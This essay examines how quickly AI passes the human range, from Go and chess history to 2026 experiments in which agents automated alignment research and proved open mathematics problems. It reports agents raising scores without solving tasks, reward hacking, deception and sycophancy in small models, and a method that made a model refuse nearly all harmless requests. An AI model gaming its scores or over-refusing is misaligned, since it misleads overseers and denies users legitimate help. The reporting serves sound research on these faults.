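A stronger Go player can give a weaker one a head start of extra stones. Among amateurs, one rank corresponds to roughly one stone, so people often measure differences in skill in stones. Strong amateurs hold dan ranks, which run upwards from 1 dan.

Go programs reached that level only late in their 30 years. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post by an amateur player, followed a program called Zen on a popular internet server, where it ranked 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. John Tromp, a computer scientist who plays at about 1 dan, had offered in the 1990s to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won $1,000 when he beat a program 4–0 in 2010, but he lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. By the post's estimate, only about a hundred active tournament players in the United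 States were still much stronger than Zen.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui five games to none. According to Scientific American, no program had previously beaten a professional without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months later and Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017.

How long AI took to pass humans at Go depends on the starting level. Counting to 2017, it took over 30 years from beginner level, eight years from 1 dan, five years from 5 dan, and about a year and a half from Fan Hui's level. MIRI uses a version of the shortest figure when it says AI took one year to cross the whole professional range. That is correct as a description of matches, but it leaves out the years when programs were better than nearly everyone who plays Go and still weaker than professionals.

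The best analogue for research among these ranges depends on who counts as a researcher. When AI overtook people who have never studied a science matters little, so the 30 years from beginner level are a poor match. One participant in an online discussion of the problem suggested counting only how good people would be after extensive training, and guessed that the median person could reach a few dan, leaving about ten stones between an unusually weak trained player and the best one. At the pace of the decades before AlphaGo, Go programs would have taken roughly ten years to gain ten stones. The gap between a new PhD student and the leading scientist in the field is perhaps similar, but research has no equivalent of handicap stones to measure it.

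### How large AlphaGo's jump was

In September 2021, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano held a long written discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether powerful AI will arrive suddenly or gradually. Christiano expects it to develop gradually, as computers, cars and solar panels did. Yudkowsky had often cited AlphaGo as a case that should have surprised people who held Christiano's view, and Christiano tried to show that it was a smaller jump than it looked.

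Christiano starts from the rate of progress before AlphaGo, which was about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. In 2012 the best programs were at 4 or 5 dan. By DeepMind's own ratings, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger than that, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. Christiano put this version within one or two stones of the best humans, because professional ranks are much closer together than amateur ones. That makes the distance from the 2012 programs to the best human five to seven stones. At one stone a year, a program should have covered it between 2017 and 2019. AlphaGo did so in 2016 or 2017, slightly early.

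Christiano granted that AlphaGo's successors were far ahead of the trend. He first estimated that they were five or six years early, then revised this after recalculating in Elo points. DeepMind placed its best system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware used during play, and some more because games between versions of a program exaggerate the differences in strength. He later added a note that his best guess was ten years, which he agreed was "a lot bigger than 5", and that he had understated how much of the gap lay below Lee Sedol's level.

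Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in Go by handicap stones. He asked what the history of chess would look like if someone measured it in pawn handicaps. The obvious measure is Elo, and anyone who can choose the measure afterwards can keep looking until progress appears smooth. Based on his own sense of Go, he thought that going from a 5-dan amateur to a 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap. He also suspected that programs had earned their 5-dan rank under narrow conditions, such as short time limits.

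The objection to measuring in stones mostly fails. Christiano defined a stone as a fixed number of Elo points, about 230, so he was already using the measure that Yudkowsky wanted. The graph he relied on also dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's doubt about the 5-dan rank is better founded. Several players commenting on the 2012 post about Zen objected that the server's ranks were inflated and that Zen would be about 3 dan in a European tournament. The post's author pointed out that a slower version of Zen also held 5 dan, then accepted that 3 dan in Europe was a reasonable estimate. On that scale, programs had two more stones to gain after 2012 than the server rank suggests.

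Knowing a trend in advance can still leave people wrong about dates. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the same rate of about one dan a year and concluded that a program might beat the world champion in about a decade. One did so in two or three years. Bostrom and Christiano agreed about the rate, but the forecast also depended on how many steps remained between a strong amateur and the champion, and on nobody suddenly putting far more effort into the problem.

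A 2026 match gives a separate check on the distances. Shin Jinseo, the strongest human player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz in an interview in *go lives* that this handicap is worth about 18 points at the start, and that Shin won the third game by 11.5. Another leading program, FineArt, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap. The conditions favoured Shin: KataGo played with its special handicap mode turned down, and Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) reports that he also had a time advantage. Professionals have also had ten years to learn from programs. Even so, a gap of two or three stones is much smaller than the eight that Christiano put between AlphaGo and its best successor. Elo differences between programs evidently don't translate into handicaps against people at anything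 like the amateur rate. Morse doesn't think Ke Jie could have won a single game without a handicap in 2017, so a program can be practically unbeatable in even games while being only a couple of stones stronger than the best humans.

The larger disagreement was about why AlphaGo happened when it did. Christiano pointed out that very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind, and AlphaGo took much more engineering than any earlier Go program. A field with so little investment can improve suddenly when a rich company starts investing in it. He thought this happens much less often in large industries, and that AI was becoming one, with fewer surprises and an increasingly clear idea of what to build next. Yudkowsky answered that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry with one.

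Christiano asked for an earlier technology, other than nuclear weapons, that had made the kind of leap Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky suggested the Wright brothers' first aircraft. Christiano replied that aircraft had to get much better before they were important, and that building them became more like an industry as they improved. He also wanted a prediction they could test soon. Yudkowsky gave none in that part of the discussion, and said he simply expected general AI to be different. Christiano conceded, however, that if AI improving AI were like AlphaZero, it "would happen extremely fast". So they disagreed much more about whether AI research resembles Go than about what would follow if it did.

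### The argument under MIRI's essay

The dispute came up again in August 2025, when MIRI posted *The Problem* on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI risk. In one passage, MIRI goes beyond the claim about Go professionals and says that AI "vastly outstrips any human's ability" to do something as soon as it can do it at all, or very soon afterwards. MIRI adds that it would be very strange if this pattern held for every skill AI already has and then broke for novel science and engineering.

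Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that the pattern doesn't exist. He said it is false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, coding, online shopping and recognizing whether a picture contains a dog. It is nearly true of Go only if "doing Go at all" means beating one of the thousand best professionals. He also asked whether "very soon" was supposed to mean ten years.

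A defender of the essay conceded that the sentence was exaggerated and gave figures that supported the objection: about eight years for Go, counting from the better programs of 2009, and about 40 for chess. The defender proposed a weaker claim, that once AI can compete at all with human professionals at some task, people usually stop being able to compete "within just a handful of years". Greenblatt found this reasonable. Another commenter pointed out that it changes the argument a good deal, since vastly superhuman AI would then arrive after the world had already had human-level AI for several years. The original sentence was still on MIRI's website in July 2026.

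The defender also argued that the stronger claim still holds for sufficiently narrow tasks. Suppose someone needs a program that recognises dogs with an error rate below 10%. The first successful neural network for images, in 2012, made too many mistakes to count as doing the task at all. Two or three years later other networks could do it, and they were faster and cheaper than people and never got tired. In the same way, Go programs supposedly went straight from useless as training partners to better than any human partner.

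A third commenter, speaking from experience, replied to the part about Go. The commenter said that Zen was already 5 dan in 2011, that people were training against it then, and that by 2014 it was useful even to players preparing to qualify as professionals. The server record lists Zen at 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, a difference too small to matter here. The commenter added that Lee Sedol still won one of his five games against AlphaGo in 2016, and that professionals almost certainly still train against each other as well as against programs.

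The dog example has a more general fault. Any steady improvement looks like a sudden crossing if one defines the task as reaching a threshold close to human performance, because everything below the threshold then counts as not doing the task, however useful it was. In research, this definition would exclude every AI that helps scientists until one can replace a good scientist. The count would then omit the years in between, when people could learn how such systems behave.

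The weaker version fits the evidence better, but it doesn't fit all of it. AI went from the level of a professional Go player to surpassing every professional in under two years. Chess programs probably took about 15 years to make the same progress, judging by their average rate of improvement. The defender called chess an outlier because simple search made weak programs useful early, while computers took decades to become fast enough for very strong ones. That may be right, but research could be a similar outlier if AI becomes a useful assistant long before it can do the hardest parts of the work.

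### Whether a simulator and a perfect score are enough

Draughts and chess had nearly everything that made Go easy to practise, including an exact simulator that took little compute and a result known with certainty. Programs still took about 38 years to cross the human range at draughts and 49 at chess, so these conditions are not enough for a short crossing in calendar time. Adding self-play to them doesn't do much more to explain a short crossing, because Samuel's draughts program already learned partly by playing against itself in the 1950s.

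Chess also shows that a simulator and a score are of little use until someone has enough computing power and a method that turns it into skill efficiently. In 2017, after four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, which was itself far better than any human. The rules of chess were the same as in 1957, and games were just as easy to score. But by 2017 DeepMind had neural networks that could learn to judge a position, a search method that worked well with them, and 5,000 chips to generate games.

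The usual objection to the argument from Go is that research has no simulator and no perfect score. This explains why research systems may not train in days as AlphaGo Zero did, but it doesn't explain the decades before AlphaGo Zero, because Go had both throughout. Someone who expects a slow crossing in research needs a further reason, such as that the right methods are still missing or that experiments will remain expensive. Someone who expects a fast crossing can't simply apply AlphaGo Zero's three days of training to research. They have to argue that the slow part, finding the methods and building the computers, is largely over for research now, as it was for Go by 2017.

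Image classification programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, by learning from photographs that people had labelled, without opponents or a simulator. A quick crossing therefore doesn't require self-play, at least over so narrow a range. But the labels gave each answer a definite score, so this case doesn't show that a quick crossing is possible without one.

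Five histories are enough to refute a general rule but too few to support a new one. The crossings that began later took less time, but this may not mean that AI is speeding up. Those in Go, StarCraft and image classification all ended in the 2010s, when large neural networks became practical. If one advance ends several crossings at about the same time, the ones that began last will be the shortest, whether or not the pace has changed.

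The choice of cases may also mislead in both directions. AI Impacts could only time crossings that were finished, or nearly finished, by 2020. This makes crossings look shorter than they typically are, because the table would leave out a task at which AI had been stuck at beginner level for 50 years. On the other hand, small teams and hobbyists did most of the early work on board games, and they would surely have needed fewer decades with as much money as companies now spend on AI.

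All five tasks in the table have a definite result. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a label is right or wrong. Judging a new theory is different, because experts may argue about it for years. These histories therefore can't be used to estimate how much longer a crossing takes without a clear score, which is the condition that matters most for research.

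## Research problems that can be scored automatically

In 2026 several groups gave AI agents research problems on which a computer scored every solution by a measure people had agreed on beforehand. An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, writing and running programs and deciding what to try next. It can test an idea, look at the score and try another, much as AlphaGo Zero could play another game. Most research can't be scored this way, but these problems show how quickly AI overtakes skilled people when it has a score to work with.

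### A weak teacher and a strong student

Anthropic ran one of these experiments in the spring of 2026, on a problem in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people want. If AI becomes more capable than its trainers, they will sometimes reward wrong answers because they can't tell that the answers are wrong. Researchers can study this now by using a small, weak language model in place of the human trainers. The weak model labels the training examples, with many mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. This is called weak-to-strong supervision, and its aim is for the stronger model to end up much better than the weak one.

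Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success as the "performance gap recovered":

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each quantity is a model's accuracy on test questions. The ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 65% right has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points between them, so it scores 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

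In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then started from the humans' code. Each worked in its own isolated workspace, shared findings with the others through a forum, and sent predictions to a server that scored them. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

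The comparison somewhat favors the agents. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours in a week, about a seventh of the agents' 800, and they were tuning known methods, not looking for new ones. Nobody knows how well they would have done with 800 hours. But agents cost only $22 an hour and can work in parallel, so a laboratory in a hurry may not care how many agent-hours an answer takes.

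One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, relied on the fact that a sound judge of two replies gives the same verdict whichever reply comes first. The method adjusted the student until its verdicts were confident and didn't depend on the order, which requires no correct labels. The agents needed some guidance to find such ideas, so the researchers gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. Detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. When the researchers prescribed a sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full training runs, whereas agents without prescribed steps first tested their assumptions with small experiments.

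The researchers tested the two best methods on other tasks to see whether they worked beyond the data they were developed on. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 at judging computer code, about double the human result on code. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It depended on the student's own guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

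Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products. Accuracy rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, so nobody seems to have tried the 0.97 method at full scale. The researchers also suspected that their way of asking the model for its preferences was too crude. The trial is therefore weak evidence that such methods fail on large models, but it gives no reason to think they succeed. AlphaGo Zero did not have to carry what it learned into a different setting, because its practice games and matches had the same rules.

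### Ten faults and 28 researchers

Anthropic published a larger experiment in August 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes how agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception, making things up, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's wrong opinion). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and saw its score.

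This time the score combined three to five public tests for each fault. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined these results using the geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method scores zero if there is a single test on which it brings no improvement. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

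The agents closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had published on at least one of the faults and could spend up to eight hours on a proposal.

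The best-known result is for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Anthropic explains that 85% is the average of the agents' final results over several runs, while 20% is the average of six human proposals. This compares the best of about 150 attempts with a typical first attempt. The two best human proposals closed 51% and 68%, although the one at 68% seems to have failed the check on general abilities. In the main run the agents reached 82%, about a fifth better than 68%, which is still a clear lead but much smaller than four to one.

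The human researchers also had to submit their ideas without trying them. All nine of their proposals on reward hacking and social bias scored zero. Under this scoring, a proposal can get a zero for neglecting a single test. Anyone who could have run the method once would have seen the problem and probably fixed it. The agents had hundreds of chances to run theirs. They needed 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human proposal, or about 32 agent-hours for a team of five.

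Chen and colleagues accept that this comparison is unfair. They add that picking the best of many noisy results makes the agents look better than they are, and that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas. They conclude that agents can find promising methods in numbers no human team could match, and that people can then refine those methods. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying AI has overtaken alignment researchers.

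Another comparison avoids the problem of untested ideas. The researchers started 30 runs from a human proposal, which the agents could develop or abandon, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well, so an experienced person's suggestion of where to begin evidently helped the agents little. The agents still benefited from published human work, since all of them could read the literature, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used one known technique. They mostly improved existing ideas very quickly.

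The improvements carried over better than in the spring. For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further trials kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced nearly all the faults in audits by Petri, a program that holds long conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour.

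A new trial also used a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap on these faults. The released Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, had closed 72%. Sonnet could tailor its examples to the kind of audit that later graded the trained model, whereas Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes, so the similar scores overstate what the agents achieved. Still, the trial suggests that the failure in the spring came from that one method or the way Anthropic tried it, rather than from a general barrier between small models and large ones.

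### When the score isn't the goal

In both experiments, some agents tried to raise their score without solving the task, and the August team flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts for this. In Go, scoring well and solving the task are nearly the same thing, because the task is to win under the rules. A language model test uses a sample of questions to estimate how the model will behave elsewhere, so the score can improve while that behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

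This can happen without any cheating. Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single test of prompt injection, in which a document contains hidden instructions that the model should ignore. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2% on a second test of the same fault and made the model worse on a third. Three more teams each worked on a single test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. All three improved their own score, but almost none of the gain carried over, partly because a model can do well on such a test by refusing nearly everything. A separate check excluded the worst of these methods, including one that left a model answering only about 6% of harmless requests.

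Combining several tests works much better than using one, but even a combined score may stop being informative near the top of the rankings. The researchers used Petri to audit methods from different places in the rankings, on a scale where 10 is the worst behaviour. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. So the agents had made nearly all of the real improvement by the middle of the rankings. The researchers treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two faults.

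If the pattern holds, it limits how far AI can surpass humans by training on an imperfect score. AlphaGo Zero could keep training for weeks after passing the best humans because a win meant the same thing at every level of play. If a score separates bad methods from decent ones but not decent ones from excellent ones, AI trained on it could quickly catch up with good researchers and then mainly get better at scoring well rather than at research.

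### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics is the field of research most like Go. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. Users have to trust only a small part of Lean, and other programs can check the proofs independently, as Lean's chief architect, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026). In another presentation, de Moura compares using Lean to playing a game. The screen shows what the user may assume and what remains to be proved, the user makes a move, and Lean works out the new position. Lean therefore serves as both simulator and verifier, as the rules do in Go.

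Proving theorems in Lean still differs from playing Go in important ways. Random play in Go produces a winner to learn from, but random steps in Lean hardly ever prove anything interesting, and an unfinished proof gets no partial credit. Mathematics also has no equally strong opponent to make the problems harder as the system improves. The systems that now do well at mathematics started as language models trained on human writing, which gave them a head start that AlphaGo Zero didn't have.

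Even a proof checked in Lean leaves a small gap between the score and the goal. Lean certifies that the proof establishes the statement someone typed in. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, whether that statement matches the famous conjecture depends on the translation, so a person has to read it. If the translation is wrong, the result is a true theorem, but not the intended one. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so a few experts can check the statement and leave the proof to Lean.

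Proof checkers have existed for decades but did little for AI for most of that time, just as the rules of chess did little for the programs of 1957. Writing a proof in enough detail for a checker took people a great deal of work. AI now does much of that work. Anthropic translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean around the beginning of September 2026, and Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, remarked that this "hardly caused a stir".

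#### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost every result came from one agent responding to one prompt.

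*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews the collection and reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions cover about 6% of all the problems the model tried. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by searching through many candidates. Most were general proofs, for which the model had to find an argument that covers every case.

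Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the results, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other results depended on human readers to find errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and two other papers that relied on its construction. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, and a Cornell mathematician told Retraction Watch that he expected further errors. A proof checker is much more valuable when AI produces results faster than people can read them, and each builds on the last, than it was to a single mathematician with a single proof.

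The most striking of the proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. The important zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in thin, narrowing regions along the strip's edges. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of 7/8 and so, by symmetry, none to the left of 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip. It follows that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8).

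Lean has checked the 199-page proof. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so there is very little room for a mistake in translation. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its usual procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more computation than the other results, which took about three hours on average.

### From school problems to open problems

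As late as 2021, AI systems struggled with primary-school word problems. Laboratories were still testing new models on such problems in 2024, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted on Willison's blog. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. That was just enough for a gold medal, which fewer than 9% of contestants win (Edwards, 2025, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*).

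Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little progress, because the five problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had managed. This is a fair criticism of the contest as a measurement, but it only means that AI probably reached the level of a gold medallist somewhat before July 2025.

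In February 2026, OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten problems from specialists' own work. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) stresses that experts had to judge the answers because they were long arguments in narrow fields. According to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts thought at least five of the ten answers were probably correct, and they changed their minds about one that had at first looked right.

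In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that Paul Erdős had proposed 80 years earlier. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, called it the only interesting result AI had produced on its own up to then. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems, which Zvi covered in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The 372 followed in October. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions similar advances at Anthropic and Google.

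AI took about ten months to go from a gold medal at a school-level Olympiad to solving a problem that professionals had failed to solve for 80 years, and less than 15 months to go from the medal to solving hundreds of open problems. Starting from primary-school word problems, it took about five years. Go programs took eight years to get from 1 dan to the top. A talented student usually takes about a decade to get from the Olympiad to important research, and some never get there.

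The date when AI passed the best mathematicians is harder to establish, because mathematicians don't play matches. AI was probably better than any individual at proving or disproving statements that someone else had written down by October 2026, since no one person has made progress on hundreds of open problems across so many fields. The model made no progress on about 3,600 problems, but people hadn't solved those either, so they aren't evidence that people are ahead. A specialist may still do better on some questions in their own field.

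In Anthropic's experiments, the agents' five days in the spring were the time a finished model spent on one problem, not the length of a crossing. A crossing would begin when AI could first do such work about as well as a novice, and nobody seems to have recorded that date. But language models that struggled with primary-school arithmetic in 2021 could not have run a research project, so this crossing, too, can't have taken more than a few years. When research can be scored automatically, then, AI has passed skilled humans at certain kinds of it within a few years, and in one well-dated stretch within about a year. These are calendar times, and the people who built the models worked hard throughout. They are far longer than AlphaGo Zero's three days and far shorter than the decades that chess and Go took.

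Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, doubts that success in mathematics means much for other fields. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complains that OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about its method. He writes that the model could be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". Outsiders can't rule out the second possibility without knowing how OpenAI trained the model.

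Some evidence counts against Marcus's doubt. De Moura reports that early in 2026 a general-purpose AI, not specially trained in theorem proving, translated a widely used data-compression program into Lean and then proved it correct. The agents in Anthropic's experiments were also general models, the kind people use for writing and programming. So a system doesn't have to specialise in a scored field to do well there. These results don't show how well the same systems do in fields without a score, which is the part of Marcus's doubt that matters most for research.

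### Who chose the problems

In all these cases, people did much of the research before the AI started. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" for the spring experiment. Wen and colleagues then built three sets of test questions and removed patterns that would have given the answers away. For the August study, researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each test they considered, and dropped the tests that didn't measure what they should. They also chose models with plenty of room to improve. Without public tests for a fault, the agents would have had nothing to work on, and Chen and colleagues worry that the most dangerous faults of future models may be the ones nobody has a test for yet.

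Open problems in mathematics become famous because mathematicians, often over generations, have judged them worth solving, found that the obvious approaches fail, and stated them precisely. Erdős's conjecture was 80 years old when AI disproved it, so the model didn't have to identify it as an interesting problem.

Wen and colleagues expect this preparation to become the bottleneck in alignment research. If agents can propose and test ideas in bulk, people will spend their time designing measures that agents can improve without overfitting to the quirks of a particular test. They also question how much research judgement still matters, since an agent that can try every idea has less need to know in advance which is best. Anthropic similarly suggests that agents could find by brute force what a researcher with excellent judgement would have found directly. That is plausible where each trial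 takes few resources and the score is reliable, but brute force doesn't help someone who must choose between two research proposals before either has produced a result.

Members of the OpenAI team behind the 2025 gold medal expected the same difficulty. They told Scientific American that the tasks a general AI will have to do are more loosely specified than Olympiad problems, and that it won't be easy to judge whether the results are correct. Even in mathematics, Lean can confirm that the proofs of all 372 results are correct, but it can't be used to judge which of their ideas are worth developing. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in these results could do much more with them, but he writes that somebody has to understand and apply the ideas first, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as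 well.

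## Judging research that has no automatic score

For most research, no program can work out which of two ideas is better, so laboratories rely on a judge, usually an experienced researcher. AI could still improve itself at such research if it had a good enough judge of its own ideas. How fast it can cross the human range depends on how good that judge has to be and how good AI judges already are.

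### Training on the better attempts

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has argued against expecting a sudden leap in AI's abilities, describes self-improvement as a loop. A model first learns from examples, so its attempts are about as good as those examples, some better and some worse. A judge picks the better attempts, and the model trains on them. Its typical attempt is now about as good as its better attempts were before, and the loop starts again. The judge can be a person, another model, or a program that runs each attempt as code and scores the output.

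The loop works only while the judge can recognise when an attempt is better than what the model usually produces. Pope calls this condition a "generator-discriminator gap" (quoted in Steven Byrnes, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, 2025). For example, many readers can tell a good novel from a bad one even though they couldn't write a good one.

Pope expects that in most fields the judge's scores will eventually stop matching real quality, and the gain will end. Suppose the judge gives slightly higher scores to proposals that cite many papers. Among the model's first attempts, those with many references may be better, because the model learned that habit from careful researchers. After enough rounds, the model cites many papers however good or bad the idea is, so rewarding citations no longer selects better proposals.

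Board games are the extreme case, because their rules determine exactly who won. Mathematical proof comes close. Pope thinks most important fields are quite different. He argues that the world would look nothing like it does if an easy, reliable test could show which of two scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies was better.

If the judge is a version of the model itself, it may also improve as the model does, and the loop could then run for much longer. But each round trains the model to score well with the old judge, even where that judge is wrong. A new judge built from that model may make the same mistakes unless something outside the loop corrects them.

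### What a mistaken judge costs

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the judge. Suppose a model produces ideas two at a time, and their quality follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On average the better of the two lies 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the worse one lies equally far below it. A judge who picks the better idea with probability q then gains, on average,

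q × 0.56 − (1 − q) × 0.56 = (2q − 1) × 0.56

standard deviations. If the model learns to produce ideas as good as the chosen ones, this is also the gain from one round of training.

| Chance of picking the better idea (q) | Gain if mistakes are equally likely on all pairs | Gain if most mistakes are on close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
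| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column follows from the formula, which assumes the judge is as likely to confuse a brilliant idea with a terrible one as to confuse two nearly equal ones. Real judges make mistakes mostly on close pairs, where choosing the worse idea does little harm. The last column accounts for this by assuming the judge sees each idea's true quality plus a random error.

By the formula, a judge who is right 60% of the time makes progress a fifth as fast as a perfect one. With the 60% judge, ten rounds raise the average idea by a little over one standard deviation, to a level that only about one in eight of the original ideas reached. A perfect judge gets there in two rounds. Needing five times as many rounds is a serious handicap for a human research group, but it may be a small one for AI, which can write and compare thousands of proposals in a day. So the loop can work with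 a research judge that is far less reliable than the rules of Go.

That conclusion depends on the other simplifications, most of which make the judge look more effective than it would be. They assume that quality is a single number, that the model learns everything it can from the chosen ideas, and that its new ideas vary as much as its old ones did. In practice, training on selected attempts tends to make a model's output more uniform, which leaves the judge less variety to choose from. The most important simplification is that q stays the same from round to round. In Pope's account, q falls because the model drifts towards whatever the judge overrates. At q = 0.5 the gain is zero, and if q falls to 0.4, each round makes the ideas worse by 0.11. The loop can stop or reverse if the judge keeps making the same mistakes, whereas random mistakes slow it down.

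The same difference determines whether a group of poor judges can replace one good judge. If 25 judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time, and the gain per round rises from 0.11 to 0.39. Thirteen such judges match a single judge who is right 77% of the time. Asking an AI model 25 times costs little, so this could be an easy solution if the model's mistakes are independent.

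One model's repeated votes are not independent, though. Suppose each vote is correct with probability 0.8 on 60% of pairs but, because of some bias, only 0.3 on the other 40%. A single vote is then right 60% of the time. The majority of 25 votes is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the second, so voting raises accuracy only to about 61%. More votes remove a model's random errors but not its biases. Votes from different companies' models should help more, but those models were trained on much the same text and probably share many biases.

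### What experienced researchers prefer

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well AI can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. The model's task is to predict which proposal in each pair that researcher preferred.

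Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, with 60%, and no other model was clearly better than chance. The estimate for people is 77%, based on comparing each preference with the scores of the two researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of what AI agents can do. So a model can be very good at carrying out tasks and still be poor at judging research.

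With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5's score is only about two standard errors above chance. If 19 models guessed at random and independently, the luckiest would score about 60% on average. A model that scores somewhat below 50% may just have been unlucky. Two other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason for longer, and it still scored 58% when it had to rate each proposal without seeing the other.

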